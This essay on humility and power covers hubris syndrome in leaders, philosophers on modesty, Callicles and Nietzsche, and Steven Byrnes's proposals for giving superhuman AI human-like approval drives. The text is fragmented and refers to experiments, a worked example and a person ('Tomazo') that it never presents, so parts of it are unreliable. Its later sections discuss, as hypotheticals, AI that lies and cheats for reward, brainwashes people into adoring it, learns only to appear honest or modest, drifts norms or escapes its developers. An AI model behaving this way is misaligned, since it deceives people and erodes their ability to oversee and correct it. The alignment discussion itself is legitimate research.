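In HuffPost's *Creon's Fatal Flaw*, Owen explains that seven of the 14 symptoms of hubris syndrome are also criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, and two for antisocial and histrionic personality disorders. The other five are new, and include using the royal "we" and identifying with the nation so completely that the leader sees its interests as his own. A leader has the syndrome if he shows at least three symptoms, including one of the new ones.

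The list also includes contempt for advice and excessive faith in one's own judgement, so the syndrome includes a loss of belief modesty and equal regard as well as boasting. Another symptom is believing that one answers to history or God instead of colleagues or the public. Benedict and Ghazzali expected God to humble powerful people, but a leader who is sure that God agrees with him has an excuse to ignore everyone else.

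The Independent reports that Owen and Davidson diagnosed hubris syndrome in David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair, and in one US president, George W. Bush. According to Hektoen International, Owen considered Harry Truman, Dwight Eisenhower, Gerald Ford and Ronald Reagan unaffected. He saw some hubristic traits in Theodore Roosevelt but thought Roosevelt also had bipolar disorder.

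*Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2010) claims that hubris syndrome tends to fade when leaders lose power. That would suggest that office changes leaders' conduct more than their values, since the man in the worked example stayed immodest even after it stopped benefiting him. But a former prime minister may be as arrogant as ever and show it less, because he has fewer people to command and less advice to scorn, and others can safely criticize him again.

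Biographies are a weak basis for any diagnosis. Biographers know how a leader's decisions turned out, and they look harder for a leader's flaws after a failed war than after a successful one. One of the 14 symptoms is incompetence caused by overconfidence, so the luckier of two equally arrogant leaders would show fewer symptoms. Owen also led a party that opposed Thatcher in Parliament, so he was hardly a neutral judge of her. And the idea of an acquired disorder depends on leaders not having the symptoms before they took office, which is hard to establish from biographies.

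Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, is more favourable, arguing that substantial evidence supports the syndrome and that psychiatrists should recognize it as a personality change following great power or overwhelming success. *The Hungarian hubris syndrome* tries a less subjective method, searching Hungarian prime ministers' spontaneous speech for signs of hubris. Comparing each leader's speech before and after taking office would help, though a prime minister may say "we" more often simply because he now speaks for a government.

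Owen and Davidson's suggested safeguards against hubris, which the British Psychological Society quotes, include term limits, "the preservation of modesty while in power" and "the ability to be laughed at". The Ju/'hoansi often laugh at their best hunters. But recommending modesty doesn't explain how a leader can keep it.

### Four explanations of an arrogant ruler

Suppose a ruler boasts, ignores advice and treats his subjects as servants. He may have sought power because he was already immodest, or power may have changed him. He may always have been arrogant in private and now have no reason to hide it. Or flatterers may have misled him about his merits. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different expectations.

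| Explanation | Before gaining power | After losing it | If a sincerely modest person gained power by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immodest people seek power | Immodest | Still immodest | He would stay modest |
| Power changes people | Modest | Modest again only if the change is reversible | He would become arrogant |
| Power reveals what was there | Modest only in public | Hides his arrogance again | He would stay modest |
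| Flatterers mislead rulers | Modest | Sees himself more accurately as the praise stops | He would come to overrate himself |

*Child, family, and narcissistic political leadership* asserts that narcissists are very likely to become leaders. That is plausible, but the paper compares Hitler, Putin and Trump, and three such leaders can't show how common narcissism is among leaders. Selection also can't fully explain the misuse of power, because the researchers chose Bendahan's leaders at random.

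It is harder to tell whether power changes people or reveals them. In their review *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis (2015) conclude that power can profoundly change people and also frees them to express themselves. In Bendahan's second experiment, over half of the leaders without extra power also made a choice they had just rejected as irresponsible. This suggests that many had never held the norm firmly, so extra power mostly exposed its weakness. The results on moral identity also fit the view that power reveals people. If Owen is right that hubris develops over years in office, that would favour change or flattery as the explanation, but his evidence is weaker.

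Flattery could mislead even a ruler with no wish to think highly of himself. According to approach-inhibition theory, people with little power hold back, so a ruler should hear less criticism than he deserves. If everyone around him praises his judgement and nobody mentions his mistakes, he may conclude that he is unusually wise just by believing what he hears. By contrast, a strong person in a Ju/'hoansi camp draws more criticism than an average one.

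Some leaders keep a critic close to restrain them when they go too far. In The Conversation's *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators*, Owen calls this critic a "toe-holder", a term he credits to Louis Howe, an adviser to Franklin Roosevelt. The arrangement works only while the leader wants to hear criticism, so it may help a modest leader stay modest but is unlikely to make an arrogant one humble.

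Flattery mainly threatens belief modesty. Equal regard should survive it better, unless courtiers also persuade the ruler that he deserves more than other people.

### Rulers who stayed modest or stepped down

A few rulers do seem to have stayed modest in power. Marcus Aurelius, who ruled the Roman Empire until his death in AD 180, warned himself in his notebook not to turn into a Caesar. Hardly anybody could have punished him for arrogance, and he seems to have written the notes only for himself, which makes them better evidence than a public show of humility. They also suggest that he found modesty hard, since he kept reminding himself of it.

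George Washington resigned his military command in 1783 and left the presidency in 1797 after two terms, though he could probably have won a third. He also cared a great deal about his reputation, and giving up power made people admire him more. José Mujica, president of Uruguay from 2010 to 2015, went on living on his small farm and gave away most of his salary. But he was still subject to enforcement, because he answered to voters and courts and people around the world praised him for his modesty.

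Giving up power isn't always a sign of humility. The emperor Diocletian abdicated in 305 and took up growing vegetables, but while in office he had made visitors prostrate themselves and associated himself with the god Jupiter.

Such cases suggest that great power doesn't make everyone outwardly arrogant, but they can't show how common the exceptions are. Historians remember Washington's resignation partly because it was unusual, and court writers have good reason to invent humility for the rulers who pay them. To estimate how common the exceptions are, a researcher would have to list every ruler of some place and period before looking at how they behaved, then find comparable evidence about each one from before and after they took power. Owen and Davidson started with a complete list, but they were looking for hubris syndrome, and a leader without it may still be vain.

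Such a list would also consist mostly of people who had wanted power. Hereditary rulers would be a useful comparison because they don't have to seek it, though their courtiers can flatter them from birth.

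## What humility could mean for an agent that really is superior

An agent that really was better than everyone at everything would be mistaken if it thought itself no better than other people. A king who believes his flatterers usually overrates himself, so learning the truth could make him humbler, but this agent would have no such error to correct. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* (2018), wrote that humility "prescribes a low opinion of our merits", and he found this strange advice for someone whose merits are high.

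Philosophers have studied modesty and humility directly, which most of the experimenters have not, and many treat the two words as synonyms. They argue from definitions and imagined cases, so their work can show what a superior agent could consistently value but not how it would behave.

A superior agent that believes only truths can still have display modesty, because keeping quiet about a merit doesn't mean denying it. It can also have rank indifference, which depends on what it wants, and equal regard, which depends on how it treats others. Only belief modesty is obviously hard to reconcile with having only true beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether a modest person needs it.

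### Can it be modest and believe the truth?

The philosopher Julia Driver argues in *The Virtues of Ignorance*, a chapter of her book *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), that modesty requires underestimating oneself in some respect, though a modest person may still think he is rather good. She counts a trait as a virtue if it generally has good effects, so modesty can be a virtue even though it rests on a false belief.

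An agent that believes only truths can't be modest in this sense, and even if it could, it would hardly feel like anyone's equal. If it worked a thousand times faster than any human but believed it worked only five hundred times faster, it would underestimate itself by half and still know that it was far superior.

*A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* (2020) raises a more general objection. If modest people lack valuable knowledge, their modesty should not count as a virtue. If they lack only trivial knowledge, they can still be intellectually excellent, so Driver has not shown that virtue and intellectual excellence conflict. A powerful agent's knowledge of its own strength is unlikely to be trivial, since it may need that knowledge to avoid hurting people.

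Owen Flanagan requires only that a modest person not overestimate himself. An agent with true beliefs about itself meets this condition, but so does a dinner guest who truthfully tells the whole table that he is the cleverest person there. Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Humility*, object to accuracy-based accounts because a person may judge his strengths correctly and still be unaware of his weaknesses, or turn hostile when anyone mentions them.

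Jason Brennan, in *Modesty without Illusion* (2007), suggests that modest people compare themselves with an ideal and other people with what is normal. This would give a superior agent a low but accurate opinion of itself, since even the best mathematician in history may have solved almost none of the problems there are. But the agent could also compare other people with the ideal, and it would find that they fell even further short. It would have learned that it was imperfect, which is useful, but not that it was anyone's equal.

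Nicolas Bommarito thinks that modesty is a matter of attention. His modest person may know exactly how good he is but doesn't dwell on it, and when he does think about his success, he thinks of the teachers, parents and luck that made it possible. Aquinas's advice to credit God for one's gifts is a religious version of this. Bommarito also requires that the pattern of attention come from good values, or from lacking bad desires such as a wish to admire oneself. A superior agent could meet all these conditions without any false beliefs, because it would owe its abilities at least partly to outside causes.

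Mason (2020) objects in *Humility and Ethical Development* that humility, in Bommarito's account, depends entirely on the values behind a person's attention. Someone might listen closely to skilful poetry readings so that he can tell a friend about them, which is kind but has nothing to do with humility. She concludes that attention is only a symptom of humility, and that Bommarito needs to specify which values produce it. Her objection matters even more for a powerful agent, because even if it rarely thinks about its own strength, weaker beings still don't know how it will use that strength.

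Whitcomb and colleagues define intellectual humility as paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Owning them includes admitting them, caring about them, and trying to correct them where appropriate. Their example is Mary, a very clever woman. When someone mentions a book as though everybody knows it, she simply says she doesn't know it.

An agent that is better than everyone can still have many limitations, so it could easily be humble in this sense. The usual objection is that a person could own his limitations and also brag endlessly about his strengths. Whitcomb and colleagues reply that a fully rational person couldn't, because each limitation corresponds to a strength. If a woman accepts that 5% of people have better memories than hers, she must also accept that hers is better than about 95% of people's, and not exaggerate it. But this rules out only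 exaggeration, so an agent that outperformed everyone could still keep that fact accurately in mind, which Whitcomb and colleagues would call proper pride.

Owning its limitations also becomes a weaker reason for an agent to listen to others as its lead over them grows. A doctor who knows she is weak on rare diseases asks a specialist. If nobody knew more than she did about any disease, she would have no one to ask, even if she admitted everything she didn't know.

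Robert Roberts and Jay Wood describe humility as an unusually low concern for one's own status and entitlements, especially when a person cares more about something else, such as knowledge. This is close to indifference to rank. Because it is a lack of concern rather than a belief, an agent that really is superior can be humble in this sense without being wrong about its abilities.

Whitcomb and colleagues offer two imaginary counterexamples. The first is Professor P, a brilliant philosopher who is too absorbed in his subject to think about status but still covers up his mistakes. The second is a woman in a mostly male profession who has to care about her status because she and her family would suffer if she didn't, and who is no less humble for it. It is unclear why Professor P would hide his mistakes if he doesn't care what anyone thinks of him. The woman is a more convincing counterexample,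 though an agent that needed nothing from anyone would not have her reason to care about status.

Mason's own answer to the woman's case is that a humble person does not value being superior to others for its own sake. A humble runner may be disappointed to come last because it suggests that she could run better, but she doesn't mind that other people are faster. Someone who really is superior can therefore be humble, provided she doesn't prize her superiority. Mason argues that prizing it involves valuing looking down on people, which is hard to combine with valuing them properly.

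That seems right, but an agent that doesn't prize its superiority may still not value other people. An engineer who floods a valley to generate electricity may not want to rank above the people who live there.

Other philosophers treat equal regard as central to modesty. Stephen Hare distinguishes a person's moral worth as a person, which never varies, from his worth as a moral person, which depends on his qualities. He thinks modesty comes from recognizing the first kind of worth. O'Hagan (2017), in *Modesty as an excellence in moral perspective taking*, values modesty as a commitment to distributing basic moral recognition fairly, and warns that accounts relying on deserved credit can reintroduce unjust hierarchies.

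People can have equal moral worth however much their abilities differ, but a superior agent could judge their abilities correctly and still deny that equality. Philosophers influenced by Kant base equal status on being a rational agent. Humans have often used reason to separate themselves from other animals, and an agent that reasoned far better than humans might draw a new line above them. Its superiority would not require this, because humans would still be rational agents however far it surpassed them.

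### Aristotle's great-souled man

Aristotle admired a kind of superior person who has no belief modesty. In the fourth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes the great-souled man, who thinks he deserves great things and is right. A man who claims more than he deserves is vain, and one who claims less is small-souled, which Aristotle considered worse and more common than vanity.

Yet many societies with humility norms would accept the great-souled man's manners. He rarely talks about himself and thinks little of praise from ordinary people. He is unassuming with people of middling rank, because acting superior among the humble would be as vulgar as using his strength against the weak.

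Pride restrains Aristotle's great-souled man, and weaker people might well prefer him to a boastful tyrant. But they couldn't expect him to treat their claims as equal to his own. He enjoys doing favours and is ashamed to receive them, because the giver is the superior party. He looks down on other people, which Aristotle thought was justified because the man's opinion of them is true.

### The case for discarding humility

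Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias* (1925 translation), thinks a strong man has no reason to restrain himself. He argues that weak people make the laws because there are more of them, and that they hand out praise and blame to suit themselves. They frighten stronger men by telling them it is shameful and unjust to have more than others. He says they are "well content to see themselves on an equality" because they are inferior. Callicles believes that the better man should, by nature, have more. He compares the education of gifted young men to the taming of lions, and imagines one such man breaking free, trampling on the rules and becoming everyone's master.

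Callicles' account of how groups restrain strong men is close to Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy, but unlike Boehm, he calls the arrangement contrary to natural justice.

Plato has Socrates reply to Callicles that the many are stronger than any one man. Callicles has just agreed that the stronger are also the better, so by his own reasoning the rules of the many are right by nature. This is a good answer to a man whom a crowd could still overpower, but it fails against an agent stronger than everyone together, because the same reasoning would make that agent's rules right.

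Socrates gives a more useful answer when Callicles retreats to the claim that by "better" he meant wiser. If a group shares a supply of food and one member is a doctor, perhaps the doctor should decide who gets what, but it doesn't follow that he should eat the most. Being better at something may justify being in charge of it, but it doesn't obviously justify taking a larger share.

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of the ring of Gyges. A shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon challenges Socrates to answer the common view that a just man with such a ring would behave no better. On this view, people accept justice as a compromise, because they can't wrong others with impunity and don't want others to wrong them.

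The ring lets the shepherd act unobserved, which makes him hard to punish, but it doesn't change what he wants. A man who was indifferent to rank might not want a throne. Most of the participants in Gächter's main experiment waited at the red light, so the claim that nobody would follow a rule without enforcement is also too strong, though they gave up far less by waiting than the shepherd would by refusing a kingdom.

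Nietzsche thought that humility served the weak by making their weakness look like a merit. In *Nietzsche on humility and modesty*, Alfano finds that Nietzsche mentioned humility in 52 passages and almost always criticized it. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche listed it among the qualities that "slave morality" honours because they help suffering people to bear their lives. In the *Genealogy of Morals*, he imagined someone visiting the workshop where people make values and reporting that they are passing off "anxious lowliness" as humility.

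On Alfano's reading, Nietzsche objected mainly to the pride that often accompanies Christian humility, because the two work against each other. He made an exception for thinkers so absorbed in their work that they don't care whether others think poorly of them. He also often praised modesty, which for him included asking only questions that one has rigorous methods to answer. So even Nietzsche could approve of a strong person who is indifferent to rank and shows some intellectual caution.

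### Does it matter where a norm came from?

Callicles's speech seems to rely on an argument like this, and readers often find a similar one in Nietzsche:

1. Weaker people created humility norms to control stronger people.
2. A norm that people created to control someone has no authority over him beyond their power to enforce it.
3. Nobody can enforce a humility norm on an agent stronger than everyone else.
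4. Therefore, humility norms have no authority over such an agent.

Boehm's evidence gives the claim about origins some support in small egalitarian societies. But Ty Raterman, whom Mason quotes, suspects nearly the opposite, that people with an interest in subjugating others may have called modesty a virtue so that those others would demand less money, influence and rights. Each account could be true in different societies. If the rule's authority depended on its origins, the same rule would then fail to bind the strong in one society and the weak in another.

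The argument's main weakness is its second premise. Laws against assault protect weak people more than strong ones, and weak people had good reason to want them, but that doesn't entitle a strong man to hit anybody. The origin of a rule can explain why people accept it without settling whether they should. Callicles's own view also has a suspicious origin, since it is convenient for the strong to believe they deserve more. He also cites Xerxes's invasion of Greece and Darius's invasion of Scythia as cases of the stronger following nature, but both invasions failed.

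Still, the origin of a norm can matter. Suppose a man's only reason for thinking boasting is wrong is that it feels wrong. He then learns that his village would have trained him to feel this way whether or not boasting did any harm. The feeling is now weak evidence that boasting is wrong, so he has to look for another reason.

A superior agent may find a reason for display modesty, such as that boasting hurts people who have failed, but this reason applies only to some audiences. He has a stronger reason for equal regard. Other people taught him to consider their interests because he could damage those interests, and that is also a reason for him to consider them.

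### Wanting to deserve praise

A superior agent might also stay humble because it wanted to be worthy of approval, whether or not anyone gave it. Adam Smith wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people want "not only to be loved, but to be lovely", meaning that they also want to deserve love. This distinction between receiving approval and deserving it underlies the sense of should. Smith thought a woman who wears make-up should get little satisfaction from compliments on her complexion, because they aren't about her real complexion. He also thought a wise man may take the greatest pleasure in doing something admirable that he knows nobody will ever praise.

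Smith thought that people admire good conduct in others, want to be admirable in the same way, and so learn to look at themselves as an impartial spectator would. If he was right, the shepherd with the ring would suffer for his crimes. Smith described a criminal who is sure nobody will ever find out, and has even persuaded himself that there is no God to punish him. The man still imagines how people would look at him if they knew, and it makes him miserable for the rest of his life. Smith said that some murderers whom nobody suspected have confessed to escape this feeling.

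Smith did not say how many such people never confess, and he allowed for exceptions. He thought that people who habitually do disgraceful things can hardly feel the disgrace, and that someone with no sense of honour, infamy, vice or virtue would feel none. A superior agent could resemble them in one respect. Consulting the impartial spectator partly means imagining other people's feelings, so an agent unmoved by real disapproval might be unmoved by imagined disapproval too. It would then need some other reason to care about being praiseworthy, such as admiring honesty and wanting to be honest itself.

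Wanting to be praiseworthy also leaves open what deserves praise. Callicles would admire a man who broke the rules and took more than his share, and would want to be like him. Smith's argument therefore supports humility only in an agent that already considers humility admirable. It also supports rank indifference better than it supports a low opinion of oneself. Smith's wise man is content with his own approval and sometimes despises even fame he has earned, but he needn't think poorly of himself.

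### Judging a change of values by present values

Suppose a superior agent regards other people's claims as equal to its own, and discovers that it could stop doing so, perhaps by rewriting its motives or just by spending a few years among people who admire conquerors. Afterwards it would take whatever it liked and have no regrets. But it has to choose using the values it has now, and by those values that future is a bad one, so it has a reason to refuse. A loving father would likewise refuse a pill that made him happily indifferent to his children, even if he were certain to enjoy life more.

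Let V be the standard by which the agent now judges outcomes, K the future it expects if it keeps its values, and C the future it expects if it changes them. It should change them only if V(C) is greater than V(K). Suppose K scores 10 and C scores 2 under V, while C would score 50 under the agent's new standard. The 50 matters only to the extent that V already gives weight to the agent's future satisfaction.

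This is a better answer to Callicles than the one about the strength of the many, because a strong man who regards a rule as his own doesn't want to break free of it, even when no one can restrain him.

But V includes only what the agent cares about, so having a habit doesn't make it part of V. Suppose Ruth and Clara never interrupt anyone. Ruth thinks other people's opinions deserve a hearing. Clara learned as a girl that her brothers would shout at her if she interrupted, and she now thinks they were wrong. Both discover that they could easily lose the habit. Ruth wants to keep it, because without it she would treat people worse by her own standard. Clara has no such reason, and if she resents the habit, she should get rid of it, judging by her present values.

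In the language of self-determination theory, Ruth's motive is integrated, whereas Clara's may be introjected. A person can follow an introjected rule for decades because guilt is hard to turn off. An agent that could edit its own motives would not have that difficulty, so it might lose an unwanted habit of modesty much faster than a human. Alfano describes a related test that Paul Katsafanas finds in Nietzsche. A person has a unified self if she acts on her values and would not disapprove of her action if she learned more about where her motives came from.

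An agent can lose even values it endorses, because it can refuse only the changes it notices. The man in the worked example might never have noticed his drift away from modesty. An agent's conclusions on reflection may also depend on whom it talks to and which questions it asks first. If it is humble about its own moral judgement, it has a reason to let others correct its values, but this also gives others a chance to corrupt those values. The argument protects arrogance just as well as humility, since Callicles would refuse a pill that made him care about the weak.

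### What weaker beings would need from it

A superior agent could easily keep speaking modestly about itself, but this would do little for anyone else. It could even be dangerous, because people who live alongside a stronger agent need to know what it can do. A Ju/'hoansi hunter can call his giraffe tiny without deceiving anyone because the others can see it for themselves. If an agent understated its strength to people who couldn't check, it would leave them unprepared.

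Belief modesty could survive in a superior agent as an accurate sense of its own limits. This would be valuable because a powerful agent's mistakes can hurt many people, and an agent that admits a mistake can stop sooner. But it would help only where the agent was likely to be wrong. Rank indifference would remove the wish to dominate people for its own sake, though the agent might still have other reasons to displace them, such as wanting to build a reservoir where they live.

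Equal regard would matter most, because it could restrain the agent even when the agent was right about everything else. How well it protected people would depend on which of their claims the agent treated as equal to its own. If the agent considered only their welfare, it might run their lives kindly and competently without ever consulting them. If it also gave them an equal say in decisions that affected them, it would have to consult them even when it already knew the best answer, and sometimes accept a worse one.

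## Whether human-like approval drives would keep a superhuman AI humble

Weaker beings can't make a superior agent give them an equal say, but the people who build a superhuman AI may be able to influence whether it wants to. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has spent years asking whether builders could do this by giving the AI some of the drives that make humans care about one another. He writes about honesty and kindness far more than about modesty, and nobody has built the kind of AI he has in mind.

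### Choosing what an AI finds rewarding

Byrnes calls that AI brain-like AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn to do roughly whatever a capable person can. A brain-like AGI would learn the way he thinks the brain does, by building a model of the world and coming to want whatever has led to reward.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarizes his view of the brain as two interacting systems. A learning subsystem starts out knowing nothing, like an untrained neural network, and learns from experience. A steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and reward signals that shape the learning. For example, the steering subsystem makes food taste good to a hungry person, and the learning subsystem learns where the bakery is.

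Programmers would write the reward function for a brain-like AGI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes calls this by far their most important chance to make the AI safe. He imagines a research group that has built such an AI, found it ruthless and willing to lie and cheat whenever that brings reward, and asked him what reward function to write instead. He has no answer he trusts, and thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction.

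He looks to humans for ideas because some of them are kind and honest. He argues that if people can do things that lead to a good future, a sufficiently human-like AGI presumably can too. A reader of his work objected that people may behave well partly because their intelligence is limited, and that nobody can build that limit into AI permanently, since someone else will copy the design and remove it. Humility may also depend on people's limits. If people are humble only because their neighbours are about as strong as they are, copying their drives into something much stronger won't copy the humility.

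Byrnes would copy two human drives. Sympathy Reward, the subject of *Social drives 1*, makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's suffering unpleasant. He thinks that a powerful AI with only this drive would want people to feel good whether or not they agreed to its methods, and might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. To prevent this, he would add Approval Reward, which makes other people's good or bad feelings about oneself rewarding or painful. He would leave out the hostile versions of both drives, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights.

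### How approval turns into pride

Suppose Anna admires her older cousin, who can't stand boasting. When Anna's team wins a match, she gives her teammates the credit, and her cousin smiles at her. On Byrnes's account, Anna's brain detects that someone she likes feels good about her, and this is rewarding in itself, much as food is. The more the other person matters to her, the larger the reward.

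A week later, Anna is telling strangers about the match, and she imagines how her cousin would react. Imagining her cousin's approval also feels good. The reward is much fainter than the one from a real smile, but she can have it immediately and as often as she likes. Byrnes guesses that a typical person might do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He noticed it in himself when he realized that he always wanted to reread one of his blog posts as soon as someone complimented it. He thinks he was imagining the other person reading along and enjoying it.

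With enough repetition, Anna comes to see herself as a modest person. Byrnes thinks that when people picture themselves from the outside, they also picture how they look to someone else, so the picture feels good when it shows something that people they admire would approve of. Anna now takes pride in the modesty her cousin admires, and she wants not to have the urge to boast. She regards any boast as a lapse, and she might take a pill that removed the urge.

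Imagined approval plays much the same role here as the ISR model did in the grid simulation, but Byrnes adds an explanation of how the reward becomes part of someone's self-image. His explanation plausibly describes everyday life, but the neuroscience behind it is much less certain. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), his preprint, tries to solve what he calls a symbol grounding problem. Anna has to learn the concept of her cousin being pleased with her, and a learned concept comes without a label, so it is hard to see how hardwired circuitry could recognize it and respond. Byrnes proposes a circuit of small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but as far as he knows, nobody has found them.

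### The same drive makes people seek status

Approval Reward made Anna modest only because her cousin admired modesty. If her cousin had admired boasting, the same drive would have led her to boast and feel proud of it. Byrnes points out that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, so a humility norm that only older people still respect may not survive among the young.

He also thinks Approval Reward causes much of people's desire for status, along with their habits of claiming credit, dodging blame and telling others what they want to hear. In an earlier essay, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he said he didn't necessarily want AGIs to seek status. But it may be hard to give an AI pride in its virtues without also making it want admiration, if both come from the same reward. Approval Reward can easily produce display modesty wherever modesty impresses people,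 but it is a poor source of rank indifference because it makes people care about their standing with others.

The wish for admiration could be disastrous in a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Byrnes describes one that brainwashes people into adoring it, then alters their brains so they can adore it more than human brains now allow.

A less extreme version already happens to powerful people. Byrnes thinks they surround themselves with flatterers because approval feels good, and that their subordinates, who especially want an important person's approval, become flatterers even if they didn't start out that way. He considers himself frank, but has felt the urge to flatter famous people he admires. Disapproval also hurts less if one ignores the critic or decides he is an enemy or unimportant. A village leader can't easily dismiss a whole camp as unimportant, but an AI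 that outperformed everyone at everything would find it easier to dismiss people this way.

### An admirer who judges the plan

An agent can want approval without being willing to get it by any means. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes describes Alex, who takes pride in his honesty and greatly admires Hugh, who also values honesty. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is another researcher's method for building AI that does only what its supervisors would want. Byrnes rejects the method but likes the aim.) Alex would love Hugh's approval, and he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it.

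Alex's choice therefore depends on when the approval is measured. Suppose Alex could fake modesty so well that Hugh would one day admire him for it. The real Hugh's eventual approval counts as +10, and the imagined Hugh's reaction to the plan itself counts as −5. Alex goes ahead if he chooses plans by the approval they will eventually bring, but not if he chooses by how Hugh, as Alex now knows him, would feel about them. The second way of choosing also protects Hugh from brainwashing, since a brainwashed Hugh would approve but the present one would not. This resembles the argument that an agent should judge a change in its values by the values it has now.

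Byrnes accepts that Alex might go ahead anyway, because the imagined disapproval is only one consideration among several. An AI would face two further difficulties, which the AI researcher Abram Demski raised about agents of this type. The AI has learned its imagined supervisor, who may differ from the real one. The imagined supervisor also can't usefully judge plans that the real one wouldn't understand. An imagined Hugh could tell an AI not to brag, but he might have no opinion on a plan to reorganize the world's power supplies that would leave humans with no say in anything, because the real Hugh couldn't have followed it either.

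### Does virtue depend on a chance of discovery?

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time over whether human-like approval drives would still keep an AI humble under an extreme imbalance of power. He presents the arguments as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist on his shoulders.

The pessimist thinks people behave well because there is always some chance that someone will catch them. Byrnes is unusually careful about honesty, and when he feels tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. According to the pessimist, he pictures this only because discovery is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could devise lies so safe that the idea of discovery would no longer make sense to it, and then nothing would stop it from lying. Approval Reward would still produce cooperation among people of similar power, who can catch and shame one another. This is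 close to Boehm's view that a group stays equal only while its members can overpower a bully together.

The optimist replies that pride in one's virtues isn't directed at a real audience. People sometimes try to be someone Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of. No one plans to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them, so this motive doesn't push people to seize control of those whose approval they want. The pessimist objects that some people write fan fiction in which their hero compliments them, and the optimist dismisses this as rare.

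A fictional character is a better judge of an agent than a courtier is, because the agent gains no hold over the character by becoming powerful. However, the character exists only in the agent's imagination, and an agent that could edit its own mind might imagine the character as more forgiving.

The pessimist concedes that pride may work for a while, but insists that in the long run people need real experiences of approval and discovery. He says people without social contact or with unchecked power tend to go off the rails. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and who he says stayed "pretty sane and humble". Lee is a weak example because he had to win elections, as Byrnes partly acknowledges by saying that Lee's power wasn't absolute, and because he repeatedly sued political opponents for defamation. The optimist's better point is that even if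 humans need regular contact with people who could catch them, engineers might find out why and build an AI that doesn't need it.

Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't much mind. But annoying someone by disagreeing with them in public hardly bothers him if he is confident he is right. This suggests that he mainly fears being dishonest or wrong, rather than disapproval. One reader replied that confidence in being right may include an expectation that others will eventually agree, in which case future approval still matters to him. Introspection can't settle this, and Byrnes has never been in a position where nobody could ever find him out.

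Byrnes concludes that virtuous motives can survive extreme imbalances of power, but that "it's not automatic" and happens only if the motives arise in a certain way. The pessimist can cite the business students who broke a standard they had just endorsed once they had power over others' money, and the optimist can cite the roughly one in four people who wait at a red light whatever others do or think. Neither group was anywhere near as powerful as the AI in the dialogue.

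In a second dialogue, the pessimist fears that an AI which wanted some outcome and also wanted to respect social norms might slowly shift the norms until they allowed the outcome, perhaps without intending to. The man in the worked example lost his modesty in a similar way, by considering only one step at a time. The optimist answers that a foresighted AI would notice the pattern and disapprove of it. Human culture drifts because no one is steering it, whereas a single dominant AI could plan ahead. Byrnes now thinks the problem is solvable in principle, but that a solution could easily go wrong in practice because it depends on the right balance between the AI's motives, which nobody knows.

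### Two ways to become proud of a virtue

Byrnes thinks that whether pride is robust depends on where it comes from. In his example, Bob is proud of knowing about wine. Bob may have picked this up because people he admires think wine is wonderful, which Byrnes calls the person-first route. Or he may love drinking wine, and that love may have become part of his self-image, which is the desire-first route. Most cases probably mix the two.

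The desire-first route is harder to explain. Byrnes suggests that because Bob loves wine, he finds it exciting to hear someone talk about it knowledgeably and comes to admire that person. Approval Reward then makes Bob want to be someone that person would admire. Bob may also feel, without quite believing it, that other people share his excitement. If this feeling were just a mistaken belief, a clever AI would soon correct it, and the pride might go too. Byrnes suspects, but isn't sure, that the feeling is instead a kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which could last.

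Byrnes distrusts the person-first route for AI. Suppose programmers make an AI care about Hugh's approval, hoping it will become honest. Hugh will sometimes approve because the AI was honest and sometimes for other reasons, but he will express approval in every case. The AI is therefore likely to learn to want Hugh to express approval. Byrnes also thinks learning to seem honest is easier than learning to be honest, because an AI that predicts people's reactions is already working out how it comes across.

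This problem seems even worse for modesty. Hugh can sometimes catch a lie by checking it against the facts, but if he rewards modest remarks, an AI that thinks little of him can make them as easily as one that regards him as an equal. Unless he can also see how the AI treats people when it has something to gain, the person-first route will probably teach it only to appear modest.

For the desire-first route, programmers would need to find something the AI already likes or dislikes that could grow into humility. Byrnes's favourite candidate is an aversion to confusion, which he thinks gave rise to his own honesty and his urge to explain things. An AI that hated confusion would want to find its own mistakes, and might come to admire people who admit theirs and take pride in doing the same. It would then be good at owning its limitations and would pass Ghazzali's test of accepting a friend's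 opinion when the friend is right.

However, it might not be modest in any other respect. Byrnes calls the AI he has in mind a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would study the dangers of superintelligence, tell people its conclusions, and keep pressing when it thought they were making an important mistake. He prefers this to an ordinary helpful AI, which he expects would flatter people. If the disagreeable AI were better than everyone at everything, it would know this and would probably mention it when relevant. Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of seems worse.

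Equal regard might also begin with a desire. Byrnes thinks everyone learns from experience how good it is to be around compassionate people, and this turns into a widespread pride in being compassionate. Similarly, people dislike being dominated, so they could come to admire those who could dominate others but don't, and then want to be like them. If Tomazo did worry about his own heart, the worry might have started this way.

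But this route seems to require having once been weak. A child depends for years on people who could mistreat him and mostly don't. An AI might depend on its developers in a similar way during training, though perhaps not for long. It is also unclear whether the AI would dislike their control as a child dislikes being bullied. If developers made it dislike being controlled, so that it would learn to admire restraint, they would also give it a reason to escape.

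### Should learned reactions keep updating?

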